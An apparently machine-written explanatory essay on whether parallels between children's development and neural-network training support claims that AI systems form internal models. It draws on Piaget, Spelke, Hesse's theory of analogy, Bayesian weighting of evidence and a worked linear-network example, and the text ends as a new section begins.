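# Whether analogies between human development and machine learning support claims about internal models in AI systems

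## The argument from human development and the terms it uses

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), a developmental analogy is an argument that because people and machines learn in similar ways, similar things form inside them. Children start with easy material, copy the people around them and go through recognisable phases, and many psychologists hold that in doing so they build some inner picture of how the world works. Developers train AI systems in ways that resemble children's learning to varying degrees, and some people conclude that the systems must have built such a picture too.

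Written out as premises, the argument is short:

1. People who learn in manner X form internal models of what they learn about.
2. Developers train this AI system in a manner like X.
3. So this AI system forms internal models of what it learns about.

An internal model is a structure inside a system that represents some part of the world and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. Similarities between human development and machine learning do not prove that AI systems have internal models, because whatever produces such models in people might be something that machine learning lacks. Some work also starts from the human case without using it as evidence. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) opens with the remark that humans develop internal models of the world, which introduces the question of whether neural networks can do the same, but its answer comes from a mathematical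 analysis.

### What X can stand for

In the curriculum version of the argument, X is the order of the lessons. A child counts blocks, then adds small numbers, then learns to carry, and after a year or two can see at a glance that 48 + 37 is not 715. We naturally say that the child has acquired a sense of quantity as well as memorised sums. Developers can also train a network on examples in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard, which is called curriculum learning. Once the network's sums come out right, people may be tempted to credit it with the same sense of quantity.

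In the imitation version, X is copying. A four-year-old watches her father lay the table for four, does it herself the next evening, and puts out a fifth plate when her grandmother comes to dinner. She copied his movements, but she also seems to have learned what the plates are for. (How much children learn by imitation is disputed.) Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to reproduce recorded human behaviour by predicting the next word that somebody wrote. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) quotes a New Yorker article in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that by making a system really good at predicting the next word "you're actually forcing it to understand".

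Hinton's argument infers what a system must have from the difficulty of the task, so it would be just as strong or weak if children never imitated anyone. *LLMs and the ZPD* does argue from child development, and it reaches the opposite conclusion. It draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a child can do with an adult's help but not yet alone, where children learn to think as adults do. The paper proposes that a language model's completion of text is a good model of the "primitive thinking" that comes earlier, and that someone would still have to teach the model to think with symbols. A developmental analogy can therefore also count against claims that AI systems have internal models, depending on the theory of development it uses.

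In the stages version of the argument, X is a sequence of fairly abrupt changes. Each change begins a developmental stage, a period in which a learner's performance has a distinct pattern. For example, a five-year-old who watches water being poured into a taller, thinner glass will probably say that there is now more water. A few years later, she will find it obvious that the amount is the same. The change suggests that something inside the child has reorganised. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) finds "striking parallels" between the course of a language model's learning and a child's, and suggests that the hierarchical structure of language may lead any learner, biological or artificial, along a similar path.

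The evidence behind those parallels is uneven. In one line of work that the review cites, researchers asked language models to play children of various ages, and the text grew more complex as the age increased, with a spurt between ages one and two. This measures how well a trained model can portray a toddler, but not the order in which the model itself learned anything. In another, more relevant line of work, researchers examined copies of models saved at different points in training and found that their internal features shifted from child-like ones to ones that appear only in the adult brain.

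*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) offers a more careful defence. It grants that language models learn on vastly different timescales and by different mechanisms, and claims only that the parallels suggest general principles about how complex abilities develop from simpler ones when a learner receives structured input. This claim is easier to accept, but it is much weaker than the conclusion of the argument above.

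### How a neural network learns

A neural network does a large amount of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats this layer after layer to produce its output, which is also numbers. The multipliers are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The network learns only through changes to its weights, which start out random, so its first outputs are noise.

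For a language model the main exercise is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the water into the taller". The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and gives "glass" a probability of 0.20. The person who wrote the sentence did write "glass". The training program now computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network did, as the negative logarithm of that probability:

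L = −ln(0.20) ≈ 1.61

Had the network given "glass" a probability of 0.25, the loss would have been about 1.39. The program wants lower numbers, and gradient descent is how it gets them. For each weight w it works out the gradient ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone changed a little, and then it moves the weight a small step the other way:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. If increasing a weight slightly would raise the loss, the program lowers that weight slightly. It updates all the weights at once, then repeats the process with the next batch of text, many times over. Developers usually add more rounds of training afterwards, for instance on examples of good answers, and these also change the weights in small steps.

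During training, the program periodically saves a copy of all the network's weights, called a checkpoint. A series of checkpoints lets researchers go back and test what the network could do early, halfway and late in its training, which they cannot do with a child. According to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), checkpoints offer a way to examine whether a network's progress tracks that of children, but differences in the quantity, kind and order of their input make the mapping hard to establish.

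The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so two sets of weights that give the same probabilities have the same loss, however differently they compute them.

### Two guides and a blocked road

Suppose two guides work in the same town. One has memorised a route between every pair of sights that visitors ask about. The other has memorised a map of the town and works out each route from it. When visitors at the station ask for the cathedral, both guides give the same correct directions, which cross a bridge. Then a burst pipe closes the bridge. The guide who knows the map works out a detour by the mill, while the guide who memorised routes either has no alternative to suggest or keeps sending people to the bridge.

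Only the guide with the map in her head has an internal model of the town. The map can be incomplete and need not look like a map, as long as its parts relate to one another roughly as the streets do and she uses it. If her colleague carried a printed map in his pocket but went on reciting, he would have a representation of the town but no internal model in this sense, because the map would play no part in his answers. The two guides behave alike on an ordinary day, but they differ in mechanism, meaning the parts and operations that produce the behaviour, because he recalls a list while she searches a map.

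The blocked road is a good but imperfect test, because a guide who had also memorised a detour for the bridge would pass it. A tester would have to close another street to check for this.

Researchers call an internal model of a system's surroundings a "world model." They have come to use the term in different ways, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) reviews several of them in search of a minimal definition.

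### Four claims that are easy to run together

People who say that a machine "learns like a child" may mean several things.

1. **Behaviour.** The system behaves like a person. The program gives the directions that the guide gives.
2. **Order.** The system learns in the same order as a person. The program got the main streets right before the alleys, as the guide did when she was new.
3. **Internal model.** The system holds an internal model of the same subject matter. Something inside the program stands for the street plan, and its directions depend on it.
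4. **Mechanism.** The system formed that model by the same mechanism. The program came by its street plan through the same process of learning as the guide.

Each claim is stronger than the one before in that it generally needs more evidence, but it does not necessarily imply the earlier claim. For example, a program could hold an excellent street plan even if it had learned the alleys first.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, illustrates the difference between claims about behaviour and claims about mechanism. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), children develop it between the ages of three and seven, with the help of pretend play, conversations about what others want and think, and joint attention (attending to the same thing as someone else). Language models get text, including fairy tales, novels and film scripts, which contain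 many words for mental states and together form a very large training set for the same skill. Stories help children too, so the two routes overlap. But a model that correctly predicts what Little Red Riding Hood will do has not learned through pretend play. Its success supports the claim about behaviour, but the claim about mechanism still seems doubtful.

Some researchers deliberately limit their claims to behaviour. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) reports a study in which 29 language models completed a 20-item written test and raters placed the answers on a scale of human developmental stages. Frontier models averaged 3.97 and smaller, faster ones 3.55, and newer models tended to score higher than older ones. The paper explicitly does not claim that the models have human developmental stages or that the ratings measure stable internal properties. The study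 compared different models released at different times and did not follow any one model through training, so the rise in scores does not show an order of learning.

### Turing, Craik and Piaget

The hope of raising a machine like a child is about as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and estimated that programming it by hand would take some sixty people fifty years. He proposed to simulate a child's mind instead and give it "an appropriate course of education". He attributed the state of an adult mind to its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He hoped that there was little to copy at birth, and compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He had experimented with one simple child machine, but admitted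 that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

This is a plan for building a machine, not an argument about what would be inside it. Turing acknowledged that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to some extent to predict what the pupil would do. The teacher is in the same position as a tourist who has met one of the two guides on an ordinary day.

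The idea of an internal model has a different source. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by modelling the world. A thinker translates outside events into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. An engineer can learn this way that a bridge will hold without first sending a train over it. Craik used "model" to mean any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that the result rises and falls as the tide does. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arise.

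Craik called the physiological evidence for this scanty. Neuroscientists have since found place cells and grid cells in the brains of rats, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* counts these as world models crucial to the animals' navigation. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine* builds a modern theory of mental representation on Craik's pairing of structural similarity with prediction. The tide predictor is a difficult case for the developmental argument because it has a model of the tides without having gone through any development. Kelvin built the model into it. The claim about internal models can therefore be true of a machine when the claims about order and mechanism are plainly false of it, and we can check whether the tide predictor has a model by examining its pulleys.

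Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, explained how a way of learning could produce a model of the world. In his account, an infant starts with schemes (he also wrote "schemata"), which are organised patterns of action such as sucking, looking and grasping. Lumen Learning's *Cognitive Development* defines the two processes that work on them. Assimilation adjusts new experiences to fit prior concepts, and accommodation adjusts the concepts to fit new experiences. A baby who sucks a rattle as if it were a bottle is assimilating. When she changes her grip to suit the handle, she is accommodating. Piaget (1955), in *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, describes a baby who does not know how to turn his bottle round because he cannot conceive of its having another side. As the child handles things, his schemes multiply and become coordinated, and he arrives at a world model of permanent objects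 in space and time, connected by causes that do not depend on him.

Accommodation looks a little like gradient descent, because in both the learner changes when something does not fit. But the child in Piaget's account acts on objects and comes to pursue novelty for its own sake, while a network that learns to predict a fixed body of text cannot act on objects or choose its training data.

### Disputes over the human premise

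Premise 1 looks like the safe part of the argument, the part about us. Psychologists do not agree on it.

Piaget divided childhood into four stages: sensorimotor (birth to 2), preoperational (2 to 6 or 7), concrete operational (to 11 or 12) and formal operational (from then on). Later researchers found much more continuity. In Piaget's hidden-toy task, infants younger than about nine months do not try to retrieve a covered toy. But Noba's teaching text *Cognitive Development in Childhood* reports that six-month-olds do retrieve it if they wait no longer than two seconds, and seven-month-olds if they wait no longer than four. Experience also affects the timing. Potters' children in Mexican villages know unusually early that reshaping clay does not change the amount. The text concludes that whether development is continuous depends on how you look at it and how often. The same must be true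 of networks, so a pattern of jumps shared by children and networks might reflect only how coarsely both were measured.

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke rejects the idea that a child's mind starts as a blank notebook. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) argues that infants have at least six systems of core knowledge, all functional at birth, which cover places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Some of her best evidence comes from animals whose experience the experimenters could control. Rats reared in the dark avoided a drop covered by safe glass the first time they saw light. Newly hatched chicks, like newborn babies, represent objects that have moved out of view. If she is right, children have some internal models before they are taught anything, so teaching cannot have produced those models. However, the line between innate and learned is not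 clean. Spelke also reports that the retinas of fetal mice generate activity resembling the flow of images past a moving animal, which might build or sharpen depth perception before the eyes have seen anything.

Gopnik and Wellman, in *Reconstructing constructivism* (2012), keep Piaget's idea that children construct their knowledge, while conceding that many of his empirical claims have fallen and that he never said in any detail how the construction works. Their child is a theory-builder, who revises beliefs about causes roughly by Bayes' rule:

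P(H|E) ∝ P(E|H) × P(H)

The probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E is proportional to how likely that evidence would be if H were true, times how plausible H was beforehand. Children get the evidence partly by experimenting in play and partly by watching other people act. The resulting theories let a child predict what would happen if she intervened in a new way, as the guide with the map can when the bridge closes. Gopnik and Wellman also describe the opposing view of the connectionists, who used artificial neural networks to model the mind. The connectionists doubted that even adults have such abstract, coherent structures, and thought the adult mind held a distributed collection of specific associations.

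The argument has to say how people form internal models, because accounts of development differ on this. On the connectionist view, premise 1 is close to false. On Spelke's view, it is true of some models but wrong about where the basic ones come from. Gopnik and Wellman would accept it if X meant experimenting and revising theories, but premise 2 would then be hard to defend for a network that has only predicted text. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who would like to build a machine that starts like a baby and learns like a child, rejects premise 2 outright for current systems. In remarks that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences published in November 2025, he told an MIT audience that today's AI can start very dumb and become very smart, but said "that's nothing like human learning", because people are intelligent about simple things from the start.

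## When an analogy can support a claim about mechanism

Even if psychologists came to agree that children who learn in manner X form internal models, the developmental argument would still have to show that machines that learn this way do too. A list of similarities between children and machines may not be enough to show that. Philosophers have studied arguments from analogy closely because scientists, judges and engineers often use them, sometimes with great success.

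### Likenesses and the links between them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. Such an argument can provide very weak support for its conclusion. For example, in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to conclude that they might have inhabitants.

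In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a way to find the weak point in an argument like this. Her method lists facts about the source in one column and the matching facts about the target in another. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns, such as the Earth having one moon and Mars having more than one. Vertical relations are those within a column, such as any causal connection between having a moon and supporting life. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hesse found that in fruitful scientific analogies the corresponding parts are similar and causal relations connect the parts on each side. Reid's list has plenty of horizontal relations but hardly any vertical ones, because it does not explain how turning on an axis would help a planet support life.

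Joseph Priestley made a stronger argument from a single similarity in 1769. A charged hollow sphere exerts no electric force on objects inside it, just as a hollow spherical shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on objects inside it. Priestley suggested that electric force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. Newton had already proved that an inverse-square law makes the gravitational forces inside such a shell cancel out, so the connection between the law and the absence of force was known for gravity before Priestley applied it to electricity.

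The philosopher Paul Bartha requires what he calls prior association, a clear link in the source between the known similarity and the feature we want to infer. He also wants some reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, and no difference between source and target that would break it.

Here is the developmental analogy in Hesse's columns.

| | Child | Network |
|---|---|---|
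| Likeness | Meets easy material before hard | May get easy examples before hard ones |
| Likeness | Copies what people do | Learns to predict what people wrote |
| Likeness | Changes abruptly at some points | Improves abruptly at some points |
| Difference | Handles objects and explores | Gets a fixed body of data |
| Difference | Starts with an evolved brain | Starts with random weights |
| Inferred likeness | Forms internal models | May form internal models |

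The likenesses are real enough, at least for some networks. The trouble is in the child's column. A girl who counted blocks before she added numbers ended up with a sense of quantity, but perhaps she would have got there with the lessons in any order, only more slowly. The four-year-old who laid the table would have put out four plates if she had only copied her father, so copying alone does not explain the fifth. And a sudden change in what a child says about the water in the glass may be a sign that something inside her has reorganised, but the suddenness did not cause the reorganisation. (Even very simple networks can learn in jumps.)

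Psychologists have theories that supply a link, but these links tend to depend on features that differ between children and networks: handling objects for Piaget, experimenting for Gopnik and Wellman, and the inborn starting point for Spelke. The philosopher Rothschild (2026) thinks AI can teach us something about human learning, but grants in *The New Associationism* that we have no well-developed theory of the mechanisms behind that learning. Defenders of the analogy could wait for one, but until it exists, nobody can say which features of childhood a machine would need to share.

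### The same answer from different workings

A defender of the analogy may try to argue from results, without the link. On this argument, the same sort of thing must be going on inside the network and the child because the network ends up doing what the child does.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information: the problem it solves (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out those steps (the implementation level). The two guides solve the same problem and both use neurons, so they differ only at the algorithmic level. At that level, a navigation app that searches a stored map is more like the guide who knows the map than her colleague is, even though the app has no neurons.

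An internal model is a representation that a system uses, so a claim about internal models is a claim about the algorithmic level. Similarity at the computational level does not settle such a claim, because a network might solve the same task as a person with different representations, algorithms or search strategies. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* makes this point about AI systems in general.

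Different mechanisms can perform the same function, a principle called multiple realizability. For example, one card player sorts her hand by putting each new card in place as she picks it up, while another picks up all his cards and then repeatedly pulls out the lowest. Someone who sees only the sorted hands cannot tell which method each player used. Similarly, a network's training loss depends only on its output probabilities, so it is the same for any two mechanisms that produce the same probabilities.

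Multiple realizability also counts against the common sceptical argument that an AI system has no internal model because it did not learn as a child does. Kelvin's tide predictor showed that a machine can have an internal model without developing as a child does.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine how researchers reason from a network's performance to claims about the mind and brain. Often the researchers rely on whether the performance approximates human behaviour or brain activity. Put in terms of mechanism, the inference goes like this:

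1. If the network works by the same mechanism as people, it will behave as people do.
2. The network behaves as people do.
3. So the network works by the same mechanism as people.

This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it has rained, because somebody may have washed the street. The abstract of a talk by Guest (University of Basel, 2021) notes that such reasoning can look at first like modus ponens, the valid form in which "if A, then B" and "A" together give "B". We could make the argument valid by reversing premise 1 to read "if the network behaves as people do, it works by the same mechanism", but multiple realizability gives us good reason to doubt that premise.

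The developmental argument appeals to a whole course of learning and not only to the finished performance. This gives it some extra weight, because a sceptic has more to explain. But a course of learning is just performance at many moments, and a different mechanism could still produce it.

The objection to reasoning from effect to cause has a limit. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a certain rash reasons this way, and she is often right when few other conditions produce that rash. How well the likeness between the child and the network supports a claim about mechanism therefore depends on how many other things could have produced it.

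### The lever and the fur coat

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, described the detached lever fallacy. He named it after a science fiction story he had heard about second-hand. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They find the lever that turns this power on, remove it from the bridge and fit it to their own ship, where it works. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to on the alien ship.

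His example from biology is an animal that grows a thick fur coat when the weather turns cold. The animal needs genes for growing fur, something that senses cold, and something that connects the sensor to the fur. An animal that grew the same coat in every season would need only the genes for fur. So the response that seems to come from the environment takes more inherited machinery than a permanent coat does. The cold supplies none of that machinery, which is why a lizard in the same weather grows no fur.

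Upbringing may draw out abilities that children already have. Children who grow up hearing a mix of incomplete languages can end up speaking a creole, a full language with a grammar that nobody around them was using. On one common reading, the children supplied the grammar and the speech they heard only triggered the process. A machine trained on the same speech would not necessarily develop a grammar.

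Yudkowsky argued against the idea that an AI would become kind if kind people raised it. His argument also applies quite well to lessons. Teachers designed their lesson sequences for pupils whose attention wanders and who may have been born with some grasp of number. If easy-to-hard teaching helps a child build an internal model because of those traits, then a developer who uses the same sequence to train an AI has copied only the teaching, without the traits that make it work.

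It carries over less well to internal models. A network has its own machinery in its layers and in gradient descent, which changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss. A kind disposition would not obviously help a network predict text, but a street plan might if the text contained enough directions. So a network could form a street plan for reasons unrelated to childhood.

The fur-coat example also has a weakness. A particular response to a particular trigger needs extra machinery, but a general ability can need less machinery than one with exceptions. A program that multiplies any two whole numbers is shorter than one that multiplies all of them except 17 and 24. Similarly, a good general learner might pick up models of many things without special equipment for each. Spelke and her opponents disagree partly about how far children are general learners of this kind, so the fur-coat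 example does not settle the matter for children, let alone for machines.

### Whether training resembles evolution, childhood or neither

The developmental analogy assumes that training a network corresponds to childhood. Others compare training to evolution, which leads to different expectations.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against the comparison with evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when the abilities of AI systems suddenly increase, as humanity's did after a long biological prehistory. Pope points out that evolution involves two processes, with learning during each animal's life taking place inside the slower process of selection. An animal's learning disappears when it dies, and selection makes one small change to the balance of genes in the population each generation. Pope estimates that even if a brain makes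 only two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, compared with a single step of selection. Humans then began to use culture to pass on what they had learned, so each generation no longer had to start again from almost nothing. Pope attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to that change.

Developers do not train AI systems by running billions of steps of learning, deleting the learner and then adjusting its starting point slightly. Pope concludes that the human jump is no evidence about AI, since its cause is missing there. His reasoning fits Hesse's account of analogy. Pope found the vertical relation in the source, looked for it in the target, and dropped the analogy when he could not find it.

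Pope gives the developmental analogy only limited support. He considers learning within a human lifetime much more informative about AI training than evolution is, but he adds in a note that he does not think it is all that informative, and he calls the comparison with evolution a "stupidly low bar".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards for its actions), said in a September 2025 interview quoted by Rothschild that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature". In supervised learning, the main method of training AI systems, the system gets the right answer for each example and uses it to correct itself, as a language model does when learning to predict the next word. Sutton observed that squirrels do not go to school, and said that even if school did work by supervised learning for people, we should ignore it because it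 would be special to humans.

Rothschild thinks Sutton is probably right about supervised learning in its literal form, since animals don't find labelled examples in nature. But an animal could get the correct answers from experience. On one influential theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and corrects itself when that input arrives, so the input serves as the answer the prediction is checked against. If that theory is right, childhood and the training of a language model share an important feature, in that the learner makes predictions and adjusts to its errors.

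A child and a network would still differ in most other ways. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* contrasts next-word training on a large, static collection of text with human learning, which is interactive, biologically limited, and constantly supported by other people. A baby is also born with a brain that natural selection has shaped over a very long time, whereas a network's weights start out random. Training therefore has to supply some of what the baby gets from evolution, as well as what she learns in childhood.

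The comparison could instead match the engineers' choice of design to evolution and the training run to childhood. This seems to be the fairest version. Some designs build in useful structure. A convolutional network, for example, treats every small patch of an image in the same way, and Rothschild notes that only networks with structure of this kind can feasibly learn to recognise images. But if Spelke is right about newborns, such a rule falls far short of their grasp of objects or agents. Anyone who infers from this comparison that AI systems have internal models would need to show that the rest of what newborns inherit does not matter.

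### Replies on behalf of the analogy

One reply is that similar problems may force similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, because there are only so many ways to form a sharp image. Perhaps there are also only so many ways to predict what people will say or where a ball will land, so a learner that gets good enough at it ends up with a model of people or of balls, whatever the learner is made of. This argument requires only that children and AI systems face the same problem and that it has few solutions, so the AI system need not develop as a child does.

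Brains and machines sometimes work alike in ways that support a claim about mechanism. Rothschild describes temporal-difference learning, a method by which a chess program learns to estimate how promising a position is. The program corrects each estimate against its own later estimates instead of waiting for the end of the game. Neuroscientists have found that dopamine signals in mammalian brains track errors in predicted reward in much the same way. This is good evidence of convergence, though the resemblance is not entirely independent, since psychologists' theories of animal learning had inspired parts of reinforcement learning. The likeness between convolutional networks and the visual cortex is weaker evidence because engineers modelled those networks on the brain.

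However, insects see with compound eyes, and learners can likewise succeed without the model we would have expected. Rothschild says, for example, that even with extensive data, today's deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observing physical systems that obey them. It seems that a network can predict motion quite well by some other means. Whether other solutions are possible depends on the problem, and probably on how much the system can memorise.

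*The New Associationism* offers a second reply, which places the analogy at a higher level. Rothschild compares the learning problems and the general form of the learning, and does not ask whether the brain contains anything like the networks that engineers build. Language models predict words, image generators predict the noise added to a picture, and game-playing programs predict how a game will turn out. In each case, engineers found a way to give the system an error that it could reduce a little at a time. This resembles associationism, an old idea in psychology that creatures learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. Critics used to say that such a mechanism was too weak to explain human thought, and Rothschild argues convincingly that the success of AI has removed most of that objection's force.

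He places his comparison at Marr's computational level, so it does not depend on hardware details. But gradual error correction is already partly a claim about steps, and that claim could just as well belong to the algorithmic level.

Rothschild's version of the analogy is probably the best one, but it supports claims about internal models less than it seems to. He reasons from machines, whose learning rule we know, to people, whose learning rule we don't. The developmental argument instead reasons from people to what has formed inside the machine. Rothschild also leaves open whether AI systems are good models of human learning, and asks only what would follow if they were. He argues that associationist training can produce a system that does not itself work in an associationist way at all, since a trained language model can do something that looks more like reasoning than like conditioning.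 If this defender of the analogy is right, how a system learns does not determine what it ends up with.

A more modest defender can say that analogies are for suggesting hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the pharmacologist Schaumann, who was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms in 1934. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that it might also relieve pain as morphine does, and trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that he was right. The curled tails were a very good reason to run the trials, but they weren't enough evidence on their own to justify relying on the drug for pain relief in surgery.

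Analogies can also waste researchers' time. For many years, some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched the light from glowing gases for the frequencies that tuning forks would produce. Quantum theory later explained the light in an entirely different way. A researcher who looks inside a network only for the structures that psychologists attribute to children might similarly overlook what the network actually uses.

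### How much a parallel is worth

Mill held that every resemblance, unless we know it to be irrelevant, adds some probability to the conclusion of an analogy. Guest and Martin's objection is that resemblance proves nothing. Both can be right, and Bayes' rule shows how. Let M be the hypothesis that a network has an internal model of some subject, and E a piece of evidence. In terms of odds the rule is:

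P(M|E) / P(not M|E) = [P(E|M) / P(E|not M)] × [P(M) / P(not M)]

The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio in square brackets. That ratio compares how likely the evidence would be with an internal model and without one.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose M, the claim that the network has an internal model, starts with a probability of 50%. We then learn that the network picked up its skills in roughly the order that children do. Suppose the probability of this was 0.8 if the network has an internal model and 0.6 if it does not. The second figure could reasonably be that high because almost any learner tends to pick up easy and common things first. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, which raises the probability of M from 50% to 57%.

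Some tests are hard to pass without an internal model, such as navigating around a series of blocked roads that no one could have memorised. If the probability of passing such a test is 0.7 with an internal model and 0.1 without one, the likelihood ratio is 7, and a pass raises the probability that the system has an internal model from 50% to 87.5%.

| Evidence (invented figures) | P(E given M) | P(E given not M) | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
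|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-like order of learning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 13% |
| Success on the blocked roads | 0.7 | 0.1 | 87.5% | 44% |

If there is an internal model, the parallel is more likely than the success (0.8 against 0.7), but it is much weaker evidence because its probability is still 0.6 if there is no internal model. People who are impressed by a parallel often consider only how well it fits the hypothesis they favour, and not how well it fits the alternative.

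With these figures, it would take seven independent parallels to outweigh the one test, and the parallels we collected probably would not be independent. If common words are easier for any learner, that one fact might explain an early success, a later difficulty and the child-like order, and we would be counting the same evidence three times.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, but we can often tell whether evidence would be surprising if a network had no internal model. Researchers can look for evidence that would be surprising by reading the network's internal activity with probes and by intervening to change that activity.

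### From matching curves to mechanism

Researchers who compare networks with people also have to decide what counts as a match. Raj Sanjay Shah, Alex Warstadt, Michael Frank and Sashank Varma set out a procedure in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, published in August 2026. It has four stages:

1. Adapt the human task so that the network can do it.
2. State a linking hypothesis, the assumption that says which measure of the network corresponds to which measure of a person.
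3. Compare the network's results with human data, above all on the conditions that distinguish one theory from another.
4. Repeat the comparison with other networks, other training and altered versions of the same network, to find out which features the match depends on.

The running example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles in which people choose the figure missing from a grid. At stage 1, Webb and colleagues turned the figures into digits that stand for shape, size and colour, so that a language model could attempt the puzzles. At stage 2, a researcher might choose to measure the model's answers, or to examine whether its internal activity reflects the relations in the grid. At stage 3, she would check whether the model makes errors on the same puzzles as people and does worse on the complex ones. According to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*,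 a match in a single model shows at most that a system of this sort can match people. Only stage 4 can begin to show what the match depends on.

Most of the hidden assumptions are in the linking hypothesis. One common choice is surprisal, the model's loss on a single word. Researchers assume that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. This often works, but different models give quite different values, and larger models do not necessarily predict human reading times better. Another choice is similarity, which assumes that things people judge to be alike lie close together in the model's internal activity. The result can depend on which layer the researcher examines.

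Prompting gives the model the same instructions as a person and lets it answer in words, which seems more straightforward, but small changes in wording can change the answers. On a test where yes is usually the right answer, a model that tends to say yes will also look more human than it is. A newer approach treats the text that some models write before they answer as a record of effort, with longer text corresponding to a longer human response time, but that text can misrepresent what led to the answer. A model may match people under one of these assumptions and not under another, so any claimed match depends on the assumption behind it.

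Comparisons with children also require a way to match training progress to age. Progress could be measured by the number of updates, the number of words the network has seen, or how low its loss is. The order in which abilities appear may be the same under all three measures, but a claim about the timing of a spurt may hold under only some of them.

Suppose a network's vocabulary grows along a curve with the same shape as a child's. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* calls such a match correlational and says it does not by itself establish shared mechanisms of change. Both learners might know "dog" before "justice" simply because they encountered "dog" more often. The child may also have stroked a dog and asked what it was called, but the curves would not show that difference in how the two learned.

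Stronger evidence would come from experiments that test whether the curve moves as the theory predicts. The paper recommends changing the training regime, the order of the data or the design of the network, and points to the BabyLM challenge, which limits training data and exposure with children in mind. If frequency explains the order in which words are learned, a network trained on text that often mentions justice should learn that word early. If the order depends on building simple concepts before abstract ones, extra exposure should help much less. Researchers can seldom run such experiments on children, because parents would not agree to them, so they rely mostly on existing differences between children and between languages.

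## How stage-like learning arises in a simple network

Some networks are simple enough that researchers can calculate their whole course of learning, rather than guess what produces it. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) presents such a calculation for a network that learns about living things. The network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, and it makes little progress for long periods and then improves quickly. Psychologists have reported both patterns in children.

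### Four living things and their properties

The paper's smallest example has four items and seven properties. The first row of the table stands for any property that all four items share, such as growing.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
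| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network receives an item and learns by gradient descent to predict its properties. Each item has its own input, so the inputs contain no information that a canary is more like a salmon than like an oak. The network can learn this similarity only from the items' properties.

The network has two layers of weights with a hidden layer of units between them. It is linear, which means it only multiplies and adds, without the simple function that ordinary networks apply to each sum. Two such multiplications in a row amount to a single one, so two linear layers can't compute anything that one layer couldn't, but they learn quite differently.

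A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the table into separate distinctions. Each one sorts the items in some way and links that sorting to a pattern of properties. It also has a strength, s, which reflects how much of the table it explains. Here the strengths are √7 ≈ 2.65 for what all four items have in common, √3 ≈ 1.73 for animal or plant, and 1 each for canary or salmon and for oak or rose. (The paper's simulation multiplies the whole table by a constant, which leaves the proportions unchanged.)

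The broad distinction is stronger because more of the table depends on it. If you know that something is an animal, you know that it moves and has no roots, bark or petals. Knowing whether an animal is a canary or a salmon only helps you predict whether it flies or swims. Saxe and colleagues show that the same holds for larger datasets in which properties pass down a branching tree and occasionally change along the way, roughly as in evolution.

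### Why the network learns in waves

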